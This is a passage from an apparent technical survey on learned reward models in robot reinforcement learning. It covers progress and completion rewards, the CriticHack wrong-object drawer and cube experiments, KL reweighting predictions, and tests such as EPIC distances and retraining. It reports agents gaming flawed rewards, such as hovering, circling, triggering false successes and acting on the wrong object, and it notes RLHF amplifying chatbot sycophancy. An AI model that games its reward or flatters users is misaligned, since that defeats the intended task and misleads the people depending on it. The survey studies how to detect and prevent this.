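In this example, the penalty per step must exceed about 0.9 to make hovering worth less than finishing. With a penalty of 0.5, hovering is still worth 80 times as much. Hindsight experience replay avoids hovering in the same way, by giving a reward of −1 at every step short of the goal and 0 at the goal. But a penalty per step also makes it valuable to end the episode. If a success detector ends it, the robot can avoid all further penalties by triggering a false positive, so it has more to gain from the detector's errors.

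Rewarding changes in progress limits the total reward because gains and losses cancel, as they did with the goal-proximity reward. The robot must lose reward when it loses progress, or it could open and close the drawer repeatedly and collect the same gain each time. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent steering a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its goal without losing any for moving away. It learned to ride in circles instead of reaching the goal.

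But rewarding a robot only for changes in progress can make it too cautious. Suppose the drawer task is 90% complete, and the last pull is equally likely to finish the job or ruin the attempt and return progress to 0. The pull gains 0.1 or loses 0.9, for an average of −0.4, so the robot prefers to stop. A user who only cares about a finished drawer would want it to try. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on reward models for precise robot work, warns that a robot can prefer a safe, unfinished state over a risky attempt to finish.

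Its remedy is to give a reward of 1 for completion and add progress only as potential shaping, $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with the progress score as $\Phi$. Hovering at 0.9 then loses 0.009 per step, which adds up to 0.9 over time. The robot loses the same amount if the attempt fails, so hovering is no better than failing. If the potential is 0 once the task ends, finishing also loses 0.9 but gains the reward of 1. The risky pull is therefore better than hovering by 0.5 on average, just as it would be with only the completion reward. *Event2Reward* (2026) combines progress and completion in the same way for simulated and real robots, and stresses that the progress score should fall when the robot undoes earlier work. Otherwise an action that loses progress can receive a positive reward.

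The guarantee depends on how the episode ends. *Tev* (2026), which trains AI agents on long tasks, deliberately keeps the credit for progress when an episode ends. A success earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25. This can favour a less successful policy. A policy that succeeds half the time and makes no progress otherwise averages 0.625, while one that succeeds 40% of the time but gets 95% of the way when it fails averages 0.643. This can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. *Tev* also measures progress exactly, against the true state of the environment. A learned score may be wrong, and when every attempt fails, any difference in reward between attempts comes from that score alone.

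Potential shaping can thus keep an inaccurate progress score from changing which policy is best, though the score may still slow learning. Shaping doesn't correct errors in the completion reward. If a success classifier wrongly accepts the top drawer, the robot is still rewarded for opening it.

### Confusing reward with value

Hovering is one case of a more general mistake. A state can have high value, meaning that it promises a lot of future reward, without earning any reward itself. Holding the drawer handle is valuable because it makes opening the drawer possible. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study learned rewards that mix the two:

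$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $r$ the intended one, and $V_*$ the value of each state for an optimal agent. The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ allow for changes of scale that don't affect behaviour. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures the degree of confusion. A progress reward paid at every step comes close to $\beta = 1$. The goal-proximity label described earlier, $0.95^{T-t}$, is the discounted value of a reward of 1 at the final frame.

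The central example has three states. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with reward $-1$, reaches a goal with reward $M$, and then returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. In the intermediate state, the agent can move on or stay.

When $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, always moving on earns an average intended reward of about 0.97 per step, the highest possible. A learned reward might be correct for the goal and the common state but give the intermediate state 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Staying there then earns a learned reward of 5 per step, while moving on earns an average of only about 1.03, because a long wait follows each visit to the goal. The agent therefore stays and earns an intended reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove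 that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to the same failure once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

People's choices can easily produce this kind of reward. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of a robot looking for treasure. A person comparing two short clips in which the robot doesn't reach the treasure will probably prefer the one where it moves closer. The standard method assumes that people compare only the reward earned within the clips, so it treats moving closer as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard method recovers the value function instead of the reward when the clips are single steps from a shared starting state and people judge them by the reward earned plus the value of the last state. In the three-state example with $\epsilon = 0.01$, this learned reward produces the worst policy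 whenever $M$ exceeds about 1.01. With longer clips, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value.

Mistaking a state's value for its reward is most dangerous when the agent can't visit the rewarding state often but can stay in, or keep returning to, a valuable state that earns little or no reward. Many goal-reaching tasks meet both conditions, since success ends the episode and the robot can keep holding the handle. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top rung, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely.

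The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of confusion to be too narrow for real tasks. A learned reward that reflects future success isn't always harmful. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and colleagues on rewards equal to an action's advantage, $Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. An agent maximising this reward still finds the best policy, because it gets a negative reward at every step where it holds the handle instead of pulling. But the agents that Knox and colleagues trained on approximate advantages did poorly.

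## Can task success rise while the agent learns the wrong goal?

Measuring the success rate catches a robot that stops at the handle and never pulls, but it misses the error that Luo and colleagues studied in *CriticHack*. They trained robot policies on learned rewards and used the simulator's record of the scene to count what the robots did. The robots got better at the requested task, but they also became more likely to perform the right action on the wrong object, by about the same amount.

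### The drawer experiment

The robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. Every rollout falls into one of three classes:

- **Success:** the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- **Wrong-object failure:** the task fails, and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.
- **Other failure:** anything else, usually a rollout that makes little progress.

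The initial policy was a diffusion policy, a neural network that starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of movements. It had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Luo and colleagues trained it further with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for 40 rounds of 126 episodes. In some runs the reward was Robometer's probability of success at the last video frame, and in others it was RoboReward-8B's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A third group of runs used the published Robometer recipe, which rewards progress at each step and ends the episode once the probability of success exceeds 0.6. The control runs used the true completion reward, which is the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, capped at 1.

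Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table gives the average change in percentage points across five runs each for Robometer and true completion, and three runs each for the others.

| Reward used for training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
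| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With Robometer's reward, the success rate rose from 17% to 27%. But among rollouts that were either successes or wrong-object failures, the share of successes fell from 55% to 52%. The robot had got better at opening drawers but not at choosing the right one. With the true reward, that share rose to 66%.

The difference is unlikely to be chance. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs, and by at most 4.1 in the five control runs. With three more runs of each kind, the average gap was 8.3 points (95% interval 5.0 to 11.6). The fault lies in the reward rather than in how the policy generalised, because Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, almost as high as the 0.64 it gave to successes.

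Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second drawer layout and a policy that had already trained on both reward models. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. They compared the same test episodes before and after training and found that both increases came mostly from other kinds of failure. Across five runs, 302 of these other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

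They also ran policies from the first layout on a physical robot arm, without further training, in a setup that matched the simulation. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures. The 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but it excludes zero. The difference in their success rates is too small to distinguish from zero with this many trials.

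These results seem to conflict with those of Liang and colleagues, who reported that a real robot trained with Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object. One possible reason is that their robot had to find a bowl among other kinds of object, whereas the drawers differ mainly in position.

### How a good accuracy score hid the problem

Researchers often summarise a reward model's accuracy by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the initial policy's rollouts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 when successes were compared with all failures. When they were compared with only the wrong-object failures, its AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

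The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure. Let $S$ stand for successes, $W$ for wrong-object failures, $N$ for other failures and $F$ for all failures, and let $\lambda$ be the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. Then

$$A_{S,F} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N}$$

The initial policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well, with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall AUROC is therefore $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, it would still have been 0.76.

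Robometer did worse in the second drawer layout than in the first. Across all the rollouts collected in the second layout, its AUROC for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures was 0.372, so it usually scored those failures above successes. Its overall AUROC was still 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer's scores depend on which drawer the instruction names by scoring the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score was below 0.02 for every class of rollout, so the scores do reflect the difference between opening and picking up. With "open the top drawer", however, rollouts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, while those that opened the top one averaged only 0.602. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin.

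Luo and colleagues attribute this to Robometer's training data. The data includes videos paired with an instruction for a different task, but these pairs come from the whole data set, so the model can often detect the mismatch from the action or the kind of object. They recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes creating such examples by keeping the robot's pose, putting a visibly different object where the gripper is about to close, and moving the real target elsewhere.

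Learned rewards can also fail to penalize a robot for putting an object in the wrong place. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. General-purpose VLMs often lowered their progress estimate after a robot dropped an object, but rarely did so when it put the object in the wrong place. But in tests built around ineffective actions and broken instructions, Robometer scored few failures as highly as a typical success. This is only partly reassuring, because a failure can become more common during training without scoring as highly as a success.

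### Which outcomes grow during training

A KL penalty is a training cost that grows as the policy's behaviour moves away from the initial policy's. It leads to a simple rule for which outcomes become more common. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces rollout $\tau$, and let $r(\tau)$ be the rollout's score. Training looks for new probabilities $\pi(\tau)$ that maximise

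$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\left[r(\tau) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, and a larger $\beta$ makes it more costly to change the policy. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one rollout to another gains nothing. This requires $r(\tau) - \beta\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))$ to have the same value for every rollout, which gives

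$$\pi(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training thus multiplies each rollout's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this has the form of a Bayesian update, with the initial policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

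When $\beta$ is large, optimisation is weak and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. An outcome $c$ with starting share $p_0(c)$ and mean score $\bar r_c$ then ends with a share of about

$$p(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean score of all rollouts. So an outcome becomes more common if its mean score is higher than the overall mean. In the drawer task that mean was only 0.32, because most rollouts were low-scoring failures, so both successes and wrong-object failures should grow.

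The table works through the exact formula with the initial policy's figures and $1/\beta = 2$.

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | Multiplier $e^{2r}$ | Share × multiplier | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | about 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

Dividing each product by their total, 2.08, gives the new shares. The multipliers for success and wrong-object failure differ by only about 6%, so the ratio between their shares hardly changes. Both shares grow, while the share of other failures shrinks.

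This calculation gives every rollout in a class the same score, so it leaves out the spread of scores within each class. To include that spread, Luo and colleagues reweighted each of the 512 initial rollouts separately, choosing $\beta$ so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. The reweighting predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over all eight Robometer runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

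Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring rollouts matter more than the class means. Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs for the diffusion network and wrong-object failures had the highest scores. In one run, training on Robometer reduced successes from 12 to 4 in 64 episodes and raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54. Training on the true reward gave 54 successes and one wrong-object failure. A falling success rate reveals this familiar kind of reward hacking.

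The same rule applies to chatbots that agree with a user's false beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that weak optimisation makes such agreement more common when agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. They add that when optimisation is stronger, a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse this effect. The size of the change also depends on how often the initial model agrees, so a behaviour it almost never shows will barely increase at first.

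Many robot policies initially act on the wrong object. *InstructMove* (2026) examined the general-purpose robot policy π0.5 on tasks with several similar objects. In most of the policy's failures, the robot lifted an object other than the one named in the instruction. When asked for the "yellow lemon", for example, it went for a yellow bottle of lotion.

### Predictions for a second task

The reweighting rule needs only the initial policy's rollouts, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions before training. In their second task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, stands nearby, and stacking it counts as a wrong-object failure.

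The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it chose a cube mainly by its position. Picking the cube in one position more often meant picking the other less often, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores of those two outcomes.

With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube had been there. The researchers made three predictions:

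- **Target in the first position, near-red decoy in the second.** Decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so wrong-object failures should grow. They rose from 20% to 69%, while training on the true reward eliminated them.
- **The same cubes with their positions swapped.** Target stacks now averaged 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52, so wrong-object failures should not grow. They fell from 18% to 0%, and success rose to 88%.
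- **Target in the first position, with training on both decoy colours.** Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube, and the policy made the same choice of position whatever the decoy's colour. Averaged over both colours, the scores favoured the target. Wrong-object failures again fell from 18% to 0%, and success rose to 84%.

The last prediction depended on applying the rule to both colours together. For the near-red episodes alone, the rule would have predicted more decoy stacks. The basic formula assumes that training can adjust the policy separately in every situation, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them.

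Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that sharing weights across questions can have a large effect. They trained a small network on 64 multiplication questions with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer to each. Both earned the same reward, so the formula predicts that the ratio between them stays constant. When every question had a different accepted wrong answer, wrong answers fell from about 13% of the rewarded answers to 2.5%, because training on the other questions made each of them less likely. When all the questions had the same accepted wrong answer, its share ended at 16% on average but varied widely between runs. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by 60 percentage points. The formula is therefore a useful first estimate, but in real training the share of wrong answers can end up higher or lower than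 it predicts.

### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test episodes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

In the drawer task, wrong-object failures can replace any other kind of rollout, so the comparison is with the mean of all rollouts. In the stacking task, the comparison is with target stacks. The check took 120 to 512 rollouts, while a single training run took 5,040. A simulator can label the rollouts, but on a real robot a person has to watch the videos, which is practical for a few hundred rollouts.

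The table shows the check's results in nine studies. The last column is the change in wrong-object failures under the learned reward minus the change under the true reward, in percentage points. An asterisk marks the two predictions that the researchers made only after training.

| Task and reward | Mean score, wrong-object | Mean score, competing rollouts | Prediction | Wrong-object rate | Learned minus true |
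|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | grow* | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | grow | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | grow | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | grow* | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | not grow | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | grow | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
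| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | not grow | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, both decoys | about 0.45 | 0.67 | not grow | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | not grow | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

(The re-rendered reward is a repair described below.)

All nine predictions were correct, but the studies are not independent because they use only three initial policies between them. The check can also be used to predict the direction of a change but not its size. Wrong-object failures scored 0.29 above the average under Robometer and only 0.07 above it under Robometer's recipe, but they grew by about 11 points both times.

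The result of the check also depends on which rollouts are compared. With the target in the second position, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, well above the mean of 0.34 for all stacking rollouts. Using that mean as the baseline would have raised a false alarm. To apply the check to a new task, someone has to work out which rollouts compete with one another, and Luo and colleagues give no automatic way to do this.

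The restricted experiment with 24 noise inputs offers broader evidence, covering both tasks, two reward models and two training algorithms. Wrong-object failures clearly grew in 11 of 29 combinations. In the 26 where the formula could be applied, the predicted and measured changes in these failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. The researchers set the strength of optimisation to match the rise in score after training, so these predictions were not forecasts. In the five drawer runs with Robometer, the growth in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with how far they scored above the average, but only 0.10 with the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures.

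The evidence comes from just two tasks, with one to eight full training runs per reward. Both tasks depend on telling objects apart by position or colour, which VLMs are known to find difficult, so the results do not show how common the problem is elsewhere. The check also detects only the kinds of failure that someone has labelled. For example, if shaking the whole cabinet were the mistake that earned the robot the most reward, the check would count it among the other failures.

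### Putting the other objects back

When the check flags a reward, training more gently only slows the growth of wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". This made the ranking worse, because the score for the top drawer was highest when the robot had opened the middle one. Training on a separate success classifier raised success by 15.8 points in the second drawer layout without increasing wrong-object failures, but the classifier needed hundreds of labelled rollouts.

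Their main fix needs no labels. After each rollout, the simulator goes back to the moment shown in each of the eight video frames, returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and renders the frame again. The robot and the named objects stay as they were. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened the upper one, the new frames show both drawers shut, so the rollout looks like a failure.

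On the drawer task, training on this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. In the stacking placement where Robometer had raised wrong-object failures to 69%, the re-rendered reward reduced them to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after training on ordinary Robometer scores, and the success rates were about the same.

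Two controls show why moving the objects back matters. The first rendered the frames again without moving anything, and wrong-object failures still grew, to between 47 and 91 of 128 stacking episodes. The second set the reward to zero whenever the robot moved an unnamed object by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 episodes, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer.

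The repair requires a list of the objects the instruction names and a simulator that can restore earlier states, so the policies could not have trained on a real robot with this reward, although they ran on one afterwards. The repair also hides side effects. A robot that knocked a glass off the cabinet while opening the correct drawer would lose no reward, because the new frames would show the glass back in its place.

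## How can a flawed reward be detected?

The check that Luo and colleagues ran before training worked because someone had named wrong-object failures in advance and labelled the rollouts that contained them. The least demanding tests require only the reward model, while the most demanding involve training new agents on it. No test can reveal an error in a situation it doesn't cover.

### Measuring the distance to a known reward

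In a simulator the correct reward is often known, so a researcher can measure how far the learned reward is from it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a way to do this without training a policy. Their distance, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), ignores scale and potential shaping, as the later STARC distance does. It takes three steps:

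1. Remove the potential shaping from each reward.
2. Choose a collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two resulting rewards over it.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

The first step replaces $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

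where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and an action drawn independently at random. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers the reward for leaving $s$, but it lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel.

Suppose a drawer is either closed or open, $\gamma = 0.9$, and averages weight both states equally. The intended reward is 1 whenever a step ends with the drawer open. A second reward adds shaping to the first, with a potential of 10 for the open drawer. A third gives 1 for opening the drawer and nothing for keeping it open.

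| Transition | Intended | Shaped | Opening only | Intended, after step 1 | Shaped, after step 1 | Opening only, after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed → closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| Closed → open | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Open → closed | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| Open → open | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

For the third reward, the average is 0.5 for transitions from a closed drawer, 0 for transitions from an open one and 0.25 overall. The reward for opening the drawer therefore becomes $1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.275$. If all four transitions count equally, the distance from the intended reward is 0 for the shaped reward and 0.67 for the third. Without the first step, the distances would be 0.38 and 0.46, so the harmless shaping would look nearly as bad as a reward that makes the robot open and close the drawer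 repeatedly.

Gleave and colleagues tested the distance on a maze where an agent must go around a wall. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and the true return of new agents trained on that reward (higher is better).

| Reward | Random rollouts | Expert rollouts | Both mixed | Return of new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
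| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward corresponded to a good agent, including in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The last reward was designed to defeat the test. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert rollouts rarely reach that spot, so the distance measured on them is tiny, but an agent trained on the reward finds the spot. Only the mixture of rollouts covered enough of the maze to expose the error.

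Later distances address other weaknesses. Because EPIC draws states independently, its first step also evaluates the reward on impossible transitions, such as jumping across the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward was never trained on such transitions, so its values there are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with recordings that cover few of the possible transitions.

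All these distances compare one reward with another, but people learn rewards mainly when nobody can write the correct one. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a reward fitted to a very large set of human judgments as a stand-in. They also suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another, since a large group that agrees is more likely to be right. But if every model learned from pictures of red-handled drawers, they may all make the same mistake.

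### Looking inside the reward model

Without a reference, a researcher can still check which parts of the image affect the score. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried two kinds of saliency map. One shows how much the reward changes when each pixel changes slightly, and the other shows how much it changes when each region is blurred. They used the maps to guess what a reward might depend on, then tested these guesses on images they had edited by hand.

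In one small grid world, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The reward network received the images before and after each step, and learned to predict the reward almost perfectly. The correct rule needs the first image, which shows where the goal is before the agent covers it. But the saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a different rule, "give 1 if no goal block is visible", since the agent hides the block by standing on it. They tested this by removing the block from the image, and the network output about 1. When they added a second block and let the agent cover one of the two, it output about 0.

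In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the reward network relied on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. It could predict rewards from this change alone. Removing the display made the network's output much noisier.

Neither discovery showed how an agent would behave. In a grid world with two goals, the first network gave badly wrong values, yet an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the noisy *Seaquest* reward also did fairly well. Michaud and colleagues concluded that their tools often flag changes in output that don't affect the best policy. The grid-world rule could still fail badly elsewhere. For example, if some object made all the goal blocks vanish, the agent would go straight to it.

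### Scoring labelled failures by type

Labelled rollouts test the reward on behaviour that matters to the user, but the result depends on which failures they include. Robometer had high overall accuracy on the drawer task but could not separate successes from wrong-object failures. In one of Luo and colleagues' experiments, its stopping rule, which ends an episode after a supposed success, fired on 73% of real successes and 89% of wrong-object failures. On videos of the physical robot before training, wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all trials.

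In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang and colleagues built separate tests for several kinds of mistake. In one, the robot makes the right motion without the intended effect, such as wiping a table without removing the stain. In another, it handles the wrong object or puts the right one in the wrong place. In a third, it undoes something it has achieved, such as by knocking over a shelf after putting books on it.

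A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Among the specialised single-camera models, VLAC-Cut was the best at detecting when a task had moved backwards, but it gave half of the failures in the first two tests a final score as high as a typical success. RoboReward was good at picking out the best complete rollouts but detected the fewest setbacks. A program that reported only elapsed time beat every real model on frame order but never detected a setback.

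The results also depend on how a researcher prompts the model. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol compared two frames at a time, it found 36% of the setbacks, and 33% of its alarms were correct. When it received the whole sequence, it found only 24%, but 74% of its alarms were correct. A test result therefore applies to the combination of model, prompt and choice of frames.

It also applies to a particular source of videos. *FailBench* (2026) notes that a typical failure benchmark uses one robot, camera placement, family of tasks and definition of failure. Its collection has 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. Successes and failures also need separate accuracy figures. When Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, tested failure detection on recordings of one robot arm, GPT-5 mini recognised every success but missed most of the failures. If nearly all the recordings had been successes, its overall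 accuracy would have been very high.

### Changing the instruction or hiding the view

A researcher can also score the same video under a different instruction, as Luo and colleagues did with the drawers. This needs few labels, because the researcher only has to know what the robot did. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that a score can rise smoothly and plausibly during a rollout even if it doesn't depend on the instruction.

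The new instruction has to be close to the old one, since Robometer could reject a request for a different action but not one for a different drawer. The new instruction can also ask for only part of the task. If the robot has put away the first of two cups, "put away the first cup" should score higher than "put away both cups". In most such pairs in Liang and colleagues' benchmark, general-purpose VLMs that received the whole sequence scored the completed smaller task higher, but the Robo-Dopamine models did so in fewer than half. This test catches models that ignore words in the instruction, but not errors that affect every instruction equally, such as scoring a nearly closed drawer as shut.

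When the view is blocked, the model should instead report that the evidence is insufficient. To test this, the benchmark includes rollouts filmed by several cameras, some with a clear view and some without. Over a third of the single-camera videos showed too little to judge the task fully. Nearly every model was less accurate with the worse view, and none of the 27 had a way to report insufficient evidence. When the view showed nothing relevant, most models that compared two frames still reported progress. Models that read the whole sequence kept their score almost constant, which is more sensible, although ordinary scoring counts it as an error.

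Allowing a model to abstain doesn't ensure that it abstains at the right time. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressLM*, told 14 VLMs to answer "N/A" if a picture did not match the demonstration they were given. The models generally handled these mismatches poorly, and Intern3.5-VL-38B also answered "N/A" to 38% of the questions that did have an answer. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions that an obstruction made unanswerable. For every model, either fewer than about 55% of its abstentions were justified or it abstained on fewer than about 55% of the unanswerable questions.

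### Training a fresh agent

Training a policy on a reward tests the reward more thoroughly, because the policy visits situations that no one thought to film. But if the policy and reward were trained together, a good policy does not prove that the reward is good. In the maze experiments, the agents that AIRL trained alongside its two rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as with the true reward. New agents trained on the finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

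Researchers can check for this gap with the retraining test. They freeze the learned reward, train a new agent on it from random starting weights, and compare the new agent with the original on an independent measure. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied rewards learned from comparisons of short clips. The original agent supplied the clips, a program used the true reward to choose the better one, and the agent trained on the updated learned reward before supplying more.

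One experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling while keeping the number of labelled comparisons fixed. The agent's total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. Each setting produced ten learned rewards, and each reward was used to train five fresh agents. Training the original agent for longer improved its performance but made the fresh agents perform worse.

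McKinney and colleagues think the choice of clips explains this. An agent that trains longer between rounds soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running. The reward network then learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but gets few examples of the progress from flailing to first steps, which is where a fresh agent needs guidance. The clips from the longest runs did cluster at high true reward, while those from the shortest were spread more evenly. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, and longer training did not clearly make the problem worse in a small grid world.

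Another cause appeared in a different grid world, where a narrow doorway joins an inside and an outside room and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original agent mostly stays there, so few comparisons involve the outside room, and a reward network can assign high values to some outside squares by accident. An agent trained from scratch on this reward may head straight for one of these squares, which the original agent rarely reaches. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

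Averaging five networks removed these failures. Every fresh agent did at least as well as the original, and the original agents performed about the same as before. The networks' accidental peaks tend to fall on different squares, so averaging shrinks them. If one network gives an outside square a reward of 3 and the other four give it 0, the average is 0.6, which is less than the reward of 1 for staying inside. This result doesn't show whether averaging would also work for larger reward models.

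The retraining test requires at least one full training run, and the new agent may fail either because the reward is flawed or because the agent trained badly. Training another agent on a reward known to be good helps to rule out the second cause. A flawed reward can also pass the test. Gleave and colleagues point out that a reward that gets only the best outcome right will still produce good agents until a change in the environment puts that outcome out of reach.

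A failed retraining test may not matter to a user who only wants the original policy and will discard the reward, but it is a serious problem for Robometer and similar models, which people freeze and then use to train many policies.

### Watching the policy during training

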